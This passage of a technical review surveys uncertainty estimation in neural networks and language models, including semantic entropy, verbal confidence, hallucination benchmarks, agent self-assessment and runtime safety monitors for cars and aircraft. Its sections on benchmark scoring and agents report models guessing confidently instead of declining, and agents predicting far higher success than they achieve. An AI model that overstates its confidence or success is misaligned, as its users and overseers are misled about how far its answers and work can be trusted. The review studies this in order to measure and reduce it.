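for any two inputs and some positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$, as *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) explains. The right-hand side keeps small changes to an image from having huge effects. The left-hand side keeps different images apart.

Spectral normalisation enforces the upper limit. It divides a layer's weights by the largest factor by which the layer can stretch any input. A layer that stretches one direction by 4 and another by 0.5 then stretches them by 1 and 0.125. Normalisation does not prevent shrinking, so the lower limit needs a residual connection, which adds a block's input to its output to give $x + f(x)$. If normalisation keeps the stretch of $f$ below some $c < 1$, the change in $f(x)$ between two inputs cannot fully cancel the change in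 $x$, and the distance between them stays at least $1-c$ times its original value. With $c = 0.9$, one block preserves at least 10% of the distance. Over ten blocks the guarantee falls to a ten-billionth, although the actual shrinkage is usually much smaller.

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) describes SNGP, which combines spectral normalisation with a last layer that approximates a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. The last layer passes the features through fixed random weights and a cosine, and training adjusts only the layer's remaining weights, which are applied after the cosine. After each training step, the program normalises the earlier layers and updates a record of which features the training data have covered. For a new image,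 the last layer uses this record to calculate a variance for each logit, and a larger variance lowers the confidence. This takes one pass through the network and little extra time.

DDU, from *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), keeps the ordinary last layer. After training with spectral normalisation, engineers collect the features of all training images and fit one bell-shaped distribution per class. The density at a new image's features is

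$$q(h) = \sum_y q(h\mid y)\,q(y)$$

and a low density indicates high epistemic uncertainty. In a one-dimensional example, pedestrians have features around 2, cyclists have features around 8, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the classes are equally common. A moose with a feature of 20 could get almost 100% softmax confidence for cyclist, but its density is about $10^{-32}$, compared with 0.2 for a typical cyclist. If the density is high, the entropy of the softmax probabilities serves as the aleatoric uncertainty. If it is low, engineers should not trust those probabilities at all.

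Testing such estimates directly requires data for which the correct uncertainty is known. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) created such data in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* by keeping the inputs of 13 real data sets and generating the outputs from known distributions over functions. SNGP was one of the two best of the 17 methods they compared. Its epistemic uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the correct values, compared with 0.38 for a related method without spectral normalisation. Adding spectral normalisation to four other methods that use a single network's features raised their correlations by about 0.1, but it made no difference to ensembles or dropout.

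Another test by Wizgall and colleagues shows that a distance can miss unusual combinations of features. They trained the methods on white wines, described by chemical measurements, and used the epistemic uncertainty to detect red ones. SNGP had an AUROC of 0.976 and an ensemble 0.968. They then compared only red and white wines that were equally far from the training data, so that the wines differed in unusual combinations of measurements. SNGP's AUROC fell to 0.547, close to guessing, and the ensemble's fell to 0.666. A classifier trained to tell the wines apart scored 0.954, so the measurements still differed enough to separate them.

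Pixel distance is also a poor measure of how much two camera images differ in meaning. Moving a pedestrian slightly sideways can change more pixels than replacing the pedestrian with something else.

Postels and colleagues examined single-pass methods in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021). Wizgall and colleagues cite their finding that such methods can detect unfamiliar inputs well and still be poorly calibrated under distribution shift. Gillis and Trappenberg cite their warning that the estimates depend on architecture and training choices. Engineers who want a vehicle to brake at a fixed level of uncertainty therefore have to check that level on shifted data, even if the method ranks images well by uncertainty.

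### Evidential networks

An evidential network outputs an amount of evidence for each class instead of a probability. Adding one to each amount gives the parameters $\alpha_k$ of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of class probabilities. If $S$ is the sum of the parameters and $K$ is the number of classes, the predicted probability of class $k$ is $\alpha_k/S$. The vacuity, $K/S$, measures the lack of evidence and serves as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

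| Image | Evidence for pedestrian | Evidence for cyclist | Predicted probabilities | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pedestrian | 98 | 0 | 99/1 | 0.02 |
| Blurred figure | 49 | 49 | 50/50 | 0.02 |
| Moose | 0 | 0 | 50/50 | 1 |

In this ideal case, one pass separates the two kinds of uncertainty. Bengs and colleagues in 2022 and Jürgens and colleagues in 2024 objected that training does not make the evidence reflect how much the network has learned. A simplified calculation illustrates the problem. In a training set of almost identical images, half have the label "pedestrian" and half "cyclist", and the network correctly predicts 50/50. A common loss for evidential networks, the squared error averaged over the Dirichlet distribution, is then

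$$0.5 + \frac{0.5}{S+1}$$

The loss always falls as $S$ rises, so training would increase the evidence without limit, regardless of the number of images. To prevent this, engineers add a penalty on evidence. With a simple penalty of $\lambda S$, the total is lowest at $S = \sqrt{0.5/\lambda} - 1$. A $\lambda$ of 0.005 gives a vacuity of 0.22, and a $\lambda$ of 0.00005 gives 0.02. The formula does not include the number of images, so the vacuity depends on the $\lambda$ that the engineers chose. The penalties used in practice are more complicated, but Gillis and Trappenberg also list sensitivity to the penalty among the known weaknesses of evidential networks.

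Supporters can reply that the evidence only has to be lower for unfamiliar inputs, whatever its scale. The basic design has no mechanism for lowering it, so later versions add one. Prior networks also train on examples of unfamiliar inputs, which helps only if the examples resemble the inputs the network later receives. Posterior networks use the density of the training features, and *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) combines such a density with spectral normalisation, much as DDU does.

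Recent tests give this reply little support. In experiments by Wizgall and colleagues, a basic evidential network was among the two worst methods at estimating epistemic uncertainty, and its AUROC for red wine was 0.482, slightly worse than guessing. Using a density does not always help either. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) tested posterior networks on ImageNet and measured an AUROC of only 0.564 for images very unlike the training data.

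### Costs and results

The table compares the methods with a single network and a deep ensemble. The AUROC figures come from Hofman and colleagues and are for images very unlike the training data. The last column, from Zamyatin and colleagues, gives the expected calibration error (ECE) in percentage points on heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

| Method | Extra cost | AUROC, ImageNet | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | ECE, corrupted |
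|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | None | 0.779 | 0.912 | 32.3 |
| Deep ensemble | A full network per extra member | 0.820 | 0.928 | 20.6 |
| BatchEnsemble | 10% more weights for four members | 0.761 | 0.905 | 30.8 |
| SWAG | Almost 2 times the training time, over 10 times the prediction time | – | – | – |
| Laplace | Negligible for the last layer | 0.821 | 0.901 | – |
| SNGP | Changed training, slightly slower predictions | 0.767 | 0.884 | – |
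| DDU | Changed training, one density fit | 0.798 | 0.935 | – |
| Evidential | Changed output and loss | 0.743 | 0.890 | – |

Hofman and colleagues also tested unfamiliar images that resemble the training data. Of the methods in the table, only the deep ensemble beat the single network on both kinds of image and both data sets. DDU beat it on CIFAR-10, but on the harder ImageNet images its AUROC was 0.681, compared with 0.777 for the single network. The Laplace approximation matched the ensemble on ImageNet but was slightly worse than the single network on CIFAR-10.

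SNGP did poorly in these tests but well in those by Wizgall and colleagues, which used tables of numbers rather than images. On ImageNet, the networks also started from ordinary pre-trained weights, and 20 more passes through the data may not have been enough to make their features preserve distance. That cannot explain SNGP's result on CIFAR-10, where the networks trained from scratch.

An engineer with a trained network can try the last-layer Laplace approximation with almost no extra computation. In experiments by Daxberger and colleagues, its calibration on corrupted CIFAR-10 images was competitive with an ensemble's. The version that did best on those images was slightly less well calibrated on uncorrupted ones.

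## Uncertainty in language models

The methods described so far were built for networks that output a label from a fixed list or a number. A language model writes its answer one token at a time instead. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, turns the logits into probabilities with softmax, and a program draws the next token from them. The probability of a whole answer $s$ to a question $x$ is the product

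$$p(s\mid x) = \prod_i p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

where $s_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before token $i$.

The probability a language model assigns to an answer is the product of its token probabilities, which reflects uncertainty about wording as well as fact. Asked for the capital of France, a model might write "Paris" with a probability of 50%, "It's Paris" with 30% and "France's capital is Paris" with 20%. All three answers name the same city, but none has a probability above 50%. Longer answers usually get lower probabilities, since ten tokens with a probability of 80% each multiply to 11%. Researchers often correct for length by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities, which sometimes works but has little theoretical justification.

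### Grouping answers by meaning

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) proposed measuring uncertainty over meanings instead. They wanted to detect confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random draws. In one example, a model correctly names the target of the cancer drug sotorasib on one attempt and names a different mutation on the next. Their method has three steps.

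1. Let the model answer the same question ten times, changing only the random draws.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A language model makes this judgement with the question in view, because "Paris" alone implies nothing about France.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the sums so that they total one, and compute the entropy over the groups.

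Some companies do not reveal token probabilities. Engineers can then use each group's share of the answers, as *HalluScan* (2026) does. If ten answers fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1, the semantic entropy is

$$-0.7\log_2 0.7 - 0.2\log_2 0.2 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 1.16 \text{ bits}$$

The entropy would be 0 bits if all ten answers had the same meaning and 3.32 bits if each had a different meaning. Grouping the answers by wording instead of meaning could give 3.32 bits in all three cases. *HalluScan* also divides the entropy by its maximum of 3.32 bits to get a score between 0 and 1, which is 0.35 here.

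The grouping step can go wrong. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when a British broadcaster launched its digital service, and some answers gave 1998 while others gave 1 October 1998. Because the full date implies the year but not the reverse, the method put these answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a likely confabulation.

### How well semantic entropy finds wrong answers

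Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open models with 7 to 70 billion weights and five sets of questions, from trivia to school mathematics. They scored it by AUROC, here the probability that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty than a right one. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings. The version that only counts answers did about as well as the full one, and it can be used when a model's text is available but its probabilities are not.

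Long answers need an extra step because they contain many claims. A program split 21 short biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 factual claims and generated questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times. The claim's uncertainty was the semantic entropy of these answers together with the original claim, averaged over the questions. This method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

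Farquhar and colleagues tested models from 2023 and withheld the reference passages to make the questions hard enough. Their finding that confabulations account for a large part of a model's errors may not hold for current models, which make fewer errors on easy trivia.

### Cost, and errors that repeat

Generating ten extra answers to every question takes a lot of computation. If all ten differ, grouping them by meaning can require up to 90 further checks of whether one answer implies another. Using fewer samples makes the estimate less reliable. Even with ten, a model that gives a different answer one time in ten will produce ten matching answers 35% of the time, and the semantic entropy will be zero. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reduces the computation by using a Bayesian estimate, which includes a measure of how uncertain the entropy is after a few samples.

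More fundamentally, semantic entropy cannot detect an error that the model repeats. If its training data contain a common misconception, all ten answers may state it, and the entropy is then zero. Farquhar and colleagues do not aim to detect such errors. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) treats the problem as affecting any detector computed only from the model's own output probabilities, and includes a "blindness test" of semantic entropy. The test draws 25 new answers and sorts them by whether they support a claim, contradict it or do neither. If all 25 support the claim, the score is zero whether the claim is true or false. More samples would not help, since they come from the same model.

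Other critics object to the probabilities themselves. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) calls semantic entropy unreliable on its own because small changes to a model can considerably change the probabilities of its answers. *Semantic Energy* (2025) replaces the entropy with a score based on the logits. The overall size of the logits, which softmax discards, might still be informative when all sampled answers agree. But the score still comes from the same model, so it may not differ between a correct answer and a misconception the model learned thoroughly.

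### Asking the model how sure it is

The alternative that needs the least computation is to ask the model for a percentage along with its answer. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found in *Just Ask for Calibration* that for models trained on human feedback, stated percentages were often better calibrated than token probabilities, with about half the expected calibration error. But Xiong and colleagues (2023) found that models mostly stated values between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five, much as people do in text.

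Language models' overconfidence is clear on hard questions. When Phan and colleagues published the benchmark *Humanity's Last Exam* in 2025, the models they tested answered fewer than 15% of the questions correctly, and their stated confidence had calibration errors above 70 percentage points. These results somewhat exaggerate the problem because the benchmark kept only questions that leading models had got wrong. Models have since become much more accurate, which narrows the gap between stated confidence and accuracy even if they remain just as confident.

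A related method, P(True), shows the model several of its own answers and measures the probability it assigns to one of them being true. In tests by Farquhar and colleagues, it had an AUROC of 0.698, even with some solved examples in the prompt. It did better with larger models, so the gap between it and semantic entropy may be smaller today.

### Reading the activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. If $h$ is the list of activations at the last token, the probe computes

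$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h + b)}}$$

and engineers fit $w$ and $b$ on questions for which they know whether the model's answer was right. With 4,096 activations, that means fitting 4,097 numbers. Since the model computes the activations anyway, the probe adds almost nothing to the cost of an answer.

A probe for correctness can in principle catch errors the model repeats, because its training examples can include such errors. In practice, its performance depends heavily on those examples. The probe Farquhar and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.687, and it did worse on questions from a different collection than its training examples. Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, also found that probes transferred poorly between tasks. Their probes performed better when they read the activations at the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Paris" in a longer sentence.

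*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a probe to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness. This requires no labelled answers, and it requires repeated sampling only during training. The probe also transferred to new kinds of questions better than probes for correctness did. *SEReDeEP* (2025) builds on the idea for models that look up documents before answering. But a probe trained on semantic entropy will also learn to give low uncertainty scores to errors the model repeats across samples.

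### Several small adapters

Almost no one can train five separate large language models, but training five low-rank adapters (LoRA) is feasible. For a layer with 16.8 million weights, five adapters of rank 8 increase the number of weights by about 2%. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, trained each adapter from a different random start and found that averaging their predictions improved both accuracy and calibration. Yang and colleagues, in *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, trained one adapter and applied the Laplace approximation to its weights, which also made the fine-tuned model less overconfident.

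Both studies used multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter, so wording does not vary. For free text, engineers would still have to group the answers by meaning. Because the adapters share the original model's weights, they are mainly useful for estimating uncertainty about the fine-tuning task, for example when a hospital adapts a model to its records with only a few hundred examples. Each adapter also requires its own pass through the model, so adapters reduce training computation and memory use more than prediction computation.

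### The argument that models learn to guess

If a model's activations contain some information about whether an answer is right, the model could use that information to decline to answer more often. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang argue that training makes errors likely and that scoring then rewards guessing rather than declining.

A language model assigns a probability to every sentence, so it can be used to sort valid sentences from invalid ones by checking whether the probability exceeds a threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's rate of generating errors is at least about twice its error rate on this sorting task, minus terms that are small if the model is calibrated and there are many more wrong answers than right ones. Sorting is hard for facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training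 data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, because the share of facts seen once is a standard estimate of the share never seen. They asked an open model three times to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew it, and it gave three different wrong dates.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know". But most popular benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for declining, so a guess with any chance of being right raises the expected score. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* likewise links confabulation to training that rewards fluent answers over declining. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold $t$ and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. Answering with a probability $p$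 of being right then has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p$ exceeds $t$. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points, so a guess that is 60% likely to be right loses 0.6 points on average.

OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini higher.

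### Objections

Wei Xing, of the University of Sheffield, argued in *The Conversation* in 2025 that users would abandon an assistant that often declined to answer, and that estimating uncertainty would make each answer more expensive. This commercial objection does not dispute the diagnosis, but it gives companies a reason to keep rewarding guesses regardless of how benchmarks score them.

The theorem also covers less than the paper's title suggests. It concerns a model that imitates its training text and has to produce an answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system which looks up answers in a fixed table and otherwise declines never hallucinates. A penalty for wrong answers also does not give the model the confidence estimate it needs to respond to the penalty. A model that is 95% confident in a misconception will still state it if the confidence threshold for answering is 75%.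 Kalai and colleagues can reply that models often start out well calibrated. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave an expected calibration error of 0.7 percentage points on multiple-choice questions before the last stages of training and 7.4 points after them. This supports the view that later training is partly responsible for poor calibration, though a multiple-choice test shows little about free text.

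Public scoring cannot fully explain guessing either, because companies that compete on the same leaderboards have produced models that guess at very different rates.

### Measuring how often models guess

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a benchmark that penalises wrong answers. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The current one has 3,000, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

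$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30 has a hallucination rate of 10/40, or 25%. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, here 50.

The table combines figures from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and from the benchmark's current page. Entries marked "about" are derived from the rounded scores.

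| Model | Hallucination rate | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | – | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | about 57% | 79% | about 12% | 67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65% | about 17% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | about 5% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | about 2% | 46 |

The Google models ran at high reasoning effort and the others at maximum. At medium effort, Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is also 4%.

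The hallucination rate leaves out the questions a model gets right, so a high rate does not mean that most of the model's answers are wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher rate than Claude Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it gets more questions right. A model with little knowledge can get a low rate by declining nearly every question. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' page, at 8%.

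Which model is best depends on how heavily errors are penalised. Under the net score, where a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, Claude Fable 5.2 leads clearly. If a wrong answer lost nine points, which corresponds to Kalai and colleagues' threshold of 90%, Fable would score about −30 and Gemini 4 Argon about +29. These scores apply only to the models' present behaviour, since a model that knew about the larger penalty might decline to answer more often.

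A model can guess less often without becoming less accurate. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September 2026 that, on the older version of the benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while its accuracy rose slightly. The rate can also go back up in later models. On the current version of the benchmark, it was 50% for GPT-6 Astra and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. It also rose from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, but Carbon answered 10% more of the questions correctly and only about 2.5% more incorrectly, which seems a good trade-off for most purposes.

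Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models scored only slightly above zero when the benchmark appeared in November 2025. Fable's score of 67 is a large improvement, especially since the current version leaves out questions that had become too easy. The company's overall index now gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the avoidance of hallucinations a weight of 5%. With these weights, a model that answers half the questions correctly and declines the rest can raise its index by adding a few guesses only if more than half of them are right. AI companies care about this leaderboard, and its scoring is now close to the reform that Kalai and colleagues want.

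### Uncertainty over an agent's many steps

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, such as searching files, running programs and reading the results. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and one failure ruins the task, a 100-step task succeeds 37% of the time. If the agent notices and repairs nine out of ten errors, the success rate rises to 90%. An agent's ability to recover from errors therefore matters as much as its error rate per step.

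Kwa and colleagues at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measured how success falls with the length of software tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 59 minutes, but for 80% success the tasks had to be as short as 15 minutes. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, pointed out that a constant risk of failure per minute would give roughly this pattern. With a half-success length of $T$, the probability of success on a task of length $t$ is

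$$2^{-t/T}$$

For $T = 59$ minutes, the formula predicts 80% success on 19-minute tasks and 99% on tasks of less than one minute. Newer agents complete far longer tasks, but if the formula still holds, a user who needs 99% reliability is limited to tasks about 70 times shorter than those the agent completes with 50% reliability.

But errors are probably not independent. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha and colleagues (2025) gave models a plan and all the facts they needed, so the models could fail only at executing simple steps. Models made more errors when their context already contained their own errors. Larger models had the same problem, while models that reasoned before each answer largely avoided it. *Reliability Scales Inversely* argues that errors compound in this way faster in larger models.

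Sampling only the final output can also miss uncertainty from an earlier step. Suppose an agent compiling a report on sotorasib writes the wrong mutation in its notes, at a step where it would write the right one 70% of the time. Every later step reads those notes, so ten samples of the final sentence will all repeat the error and have a semantic entropy of zero. Ten complete runs from the beginning would disagree, with an expected split of seven to three and an entropy of 0.88 bits. However, ten complete runs take ten times as much computation as the task itself, and repeating the task is unsafe if the agent sends emails or spends money along the way.

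Asking the agent for its chance of success takes much less computation, but the answers are too optimistic. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour and colleagues (2026) asked agents for estimates before, during and after tasks. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. Estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than those made after it, even though the agent had less information then. Asking the agent to look for bugs in the finished work gave the best calibration.

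## Acting on uncertainty while a system runs

An uncertainty estimate can prevent an accident only if the system behaves differently when the estimate is high. In a car, the network labels an object, and a run-time monitor compares the label's uncertainty score with a threshold. The driving software uses the label only if the score is below the threshold. Otherwise, it slows the car down, switches to a simpler fallback or asks a person. Researchers call this selective prediction because the system accepts only some of the network's answers.

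Suppose a network labels 1,000 frames and gets 50 wrong. The monitor rejects the 100 frames with the highest uncertainty scores, and 35 of those labels are wrong. The 900 accepted frames contain the other 15 errors, so the error rate falls from 5% to 1.7%. The other 65 rejected labels are correct, so they are false alarms.

At 30 frames per second, that rate means about two false alarms every second. Engineers can avoid most of them by making the system react only when the score stays high for several frames. Waiting for five frames takes a sixth of a second, in which a car at 20 metres per second travels about 3 metres. Uber's one-second pause before emergency braking had the same purpose, but a car travels much farther in that time.

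The fallback also has to be safer than trusting the label. Stopping is usually safe on a quiet street but not on a freeway. A person used as the fallback can also be wrong, like the remote assistant who misjudged the school bus in Austin.

### Choosing the threshold

A lower threshold catches more errors but raises more false alarms. Here are three settings for the same 1,000 frames.

| Frames rejected | Errors caught | False alarms | Error rate among accepted frames |
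|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 100 | 35 | 65 | 1.7% |
| 300 | 45 | 255 | 0.7% |

A risk curve plots the last column against the share of frames accepted, for every possible threshold. With a perfect score, the error rate would fall to zero after 50 rejections, while with a useless score it would stay at about 5% however many frames the monitor rejected.

If the score is a calibrated probability of error, engineers can set the threshold by comparing how bad it is to accept an error with how bad it is to slow down needlessly. If accepting an error is 50 times as bad, the car should slow down whenever the probability of error exceeds 1 in 50, or 2%. Few people would agree on such a ratio when pedestrians are at risk, and the rule fails if the probabilities are wrong.

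*Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) starts from a requirement on the whole process. In one example, a network inspects factory products and passes doubtful ones to a human, and fewer than 1 in 10,000 shipped products may be defective. If the network alone would let 20 defective products in 10,000 through, the monitor has to catch more than 95% of those errors. By the formula for rare failures, showing at 95% confidence that the process meets the 1 in 10,000 limit takes about 30,000 shipped products without a defect.

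Weiss and Tonella (2021), in *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring*, set the uncertainty threshold using only the false-alarm rate because, they argue, the errors engineers already know about may not resemble those a system will make in use. Engineers choose an acceptable rate, such as 10%, and set the threshold so that 10% of the correct answers on a validation set have uncertainty above it. This controls false alarms under similar conditions but does not guarantee that the monitor will catch any particular share of errors.

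### Tests on image classifiers

Weiss and Tonella tested such monitors on handwritten digits, the small photographs of CIFAR-10, European traffic signs and ImageNet. They compared single networks, dropout and ensembles, and repeated the tests on corrupted images without changing the thresholds. The table gives their results for the simplest monitor, the softmax confidence of a single network, at a 10% false-alarm rate. The number before each arrow is the accuracy on all images, and the number after it is the accuracy on accepted images.

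| Data | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accepted | Accuracy, corrupted images | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 96% → 99% | 88% | 74% → 96% | 48% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82% → 90% | 80% | 82% → 89% | 81% |
| Traffic signs | 81% → 97% | 75% | 79% → 97% | 70% |
| ImageNet | 74% → 84% | 79% | 50% → 75% | 54% |

The monitor helped in every case, but it rejected more than half of the corrupted digit images. The figures imply that it rejected well over a third of the correct answers on those images, although the engineers had set a target of 10%. A car with this monitor would spend much of a foggy day in its fallback mode. On uncorrupted ImageNet images, one in six accepted answers was still wrong.

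No monitor was best on all the data. Ensembles ranked well overall, and about 20 networks were enough. Softmax confidence did better than dropout on average, despite its weaker theoretical basis.

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics* (Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues, 2020) instead measures errors as a share of all images. The remaining error rate is the share of all images that the monitor accepts and the network labels wrongly. The remaining accuracy rate is the share that the monitor accepts and the network labels correctly. In the example above, these are 1.5% and 88.5%. Dividing by all images prevents a monitor from looking good merely by accepting a few easy ones, since its remaining accuracy rate would then be very low.

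They compared five methods on digits, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. One of them, learned confidence, trains a network to output a confidence $c$ along with its class probabilities. During training, the network can lower $c$ to get a hint, which moves the probability $p$ of the correct class to $cp + (1-c)$. The loss is

$$-\log\big(cp + 1 - c\big) - \lambda \log c$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $p = 0.2$, lowering $c$ from 1 to 0.5 reduces the loss from 1.61 to 0.86. With $p = 0.9$, the same change raises the loss from 0.11 to 0.40. Lowering confidence therefore reduces the training loss only where the network would otherwise predict poorly.

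Ensembles of seven networks gave the best results on all three data sets. On CIFAR-10, the remaining error rate could fall from almost 12% to 2% if engineers accepted a remaining accuracy rate of 75%. The monitor would then reject about 23% of the images, more than half of which the network had classified correctly. Softmax did surprisingly well with a small network on traffic signs, but was much less useful for removing errors with a larger network on CIFAR-10.

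The choice of method seems to matter less on ordinary images. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested 18 methods on ImageNet and found that most were within 0.03 of each other in accuracy averaged over all acceptance rates.

### Monitors for driving

Driving is a harder test, because failures are rare and a wrong path can look as smooth as a right one. *Centaur* (2025) reports how well an evidential score identified the failures of TransFuser, a network that plans a car's path. At the lowest threshold, the score flagged 47% of the failures, but only 35% of all its classifications were correct. It must therefore have flagged at least 65% of the successes, so it flagged successes more often than failures and did worse than random flagging. At the highest threshold, 71% of the classifications were correct, but the score flagged only 7% of the failures.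 Accuracy is a poor guide here because a monitor that never raises an alarm is also accurate when failures are rare.

Other monitors learn from recorded failures. Advani (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested whether such a monitor needs the network's activations. For VAD, a network that plans a path, a probe on the activations had an AUROC of 0.868, while a monitor that used only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path reached 0.924. For LaneSegNet, which maps lanes, the figures were 0.780 for the activations and 0.825 for the outputs alone. Engineers can thus monitor a network without access to its internals. A probe's success at predicting failures is also limited evidence about their causes, because the probe may have found only information already present in the planned path.

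*AutoAgent0* (2026) relies less on the driving network's own assessments. Separate detectors analyse the scene, and fixed rules check each planned path for collisions and other problems. If no path passes, a vision-language model chooses a manoeuvre such as braking, steering round the obstacle or reversing, and the rules check that too. In simulations, this raised the success rates of all three driving networks tested and nearly eliminated collisions with pedestrians and animals. In some cases, the car avoided a collision but got stuck because no available manoeuvre passed the check. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) addresses this trade-off with the standard that a monitor should make a system safer without making it less available.

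### Passing probabilities from one component to the next

A monitor reduces uncertainty to a yes or a no. In *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, McAllister, Gal and colleagues (2017) proposed preserving more of it by having perception pass probabilities, instead of single labels, to the component that predicts movements. That component would then pass probabilities to the planner, the only component that would make a hard decision.

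Their example is an oncoming car that is about to turn across the path of a self-driving one. Suppose perception gives a 70% probability that the car's indicator is off and 30% that it is on. Cars with the indicator on turn 90% of the time, and the others turn 5% of the time. If perception passes on only the label "off", the predicted risk of a turn is 5%. If it passes on both probabilities, the risk is

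$$0.7 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.305$$

A planner that slows down at any risk above 10% would drive on in the first case and slow down in the second, although perception made the same mistake in both.

McAllister and colleagues acknowledged that sending many samples from a distribution, one way to pass it on, may be too slow in a moving car. They also knew of no research on predicting movements from uncertain perception. Later systems have used parts of the idea. Two planners described in *AutoAgent0* use uncertainty mainly to trigger a safer mode. Fallback-Safe MPC (2023) monitors perception and always keeps a fallback possible, while SODA-MPC (2025) switches to a more cautious controller when an ensemble's uncertainty is high.

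An aircraft landing system comes closer to the original proposal. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a network to locate runway corners in a camera image and estimate a standard deviation for each coordinate. A conventional program then finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the corners, giving less weight to the uncertain ones. The standard deviations were well calibrated on a set of runway images.

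### When one estimate is miscalibrated

Passing on probabilities helps only if they are roughly right. Suppose perception is overconfident and puts the probability that the indicator is off at 98% instead of 70%. The predicted risk of a turn is then 6.7%, and the planner drives on as it would have with a single label.

Combining sensors can increase confidence in a wrong estimate. Suppose a pedestrian is 25 metres away. The radar measures 25 metres with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the camera network wrongly estimates 20 metres with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The usual formula weights each estimate by one over its variance, so the camera counts four times as much as the radar and the result is 21 metres. The planner therefore receives a distance that is 4 metres too short, with a standard deviation of 0.45 metres, smaller than either sensor's. If the camera network had reported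 a standard deviation of 4 metres, the result would have been 24.7 metres.

Valentin and colleagues warn that the network can be confident and badly wrong on unfamiliar images, so they added a check adapted from satellite navigation. After finding the best position, the program calculates where the corners should appear and compares that with where the network put them. Four corners give eight coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation account for six unknowns, which leaves two coordinates' worth of information for the check. The program divides each discrepancy by its standard deviation, squares the result and adds up the squares. If the standard deviations are right, a sum of $x$ or more should occur with probability $e^{-x/2}$, so a sum of 16 or more should occur about once in 3,000 images.

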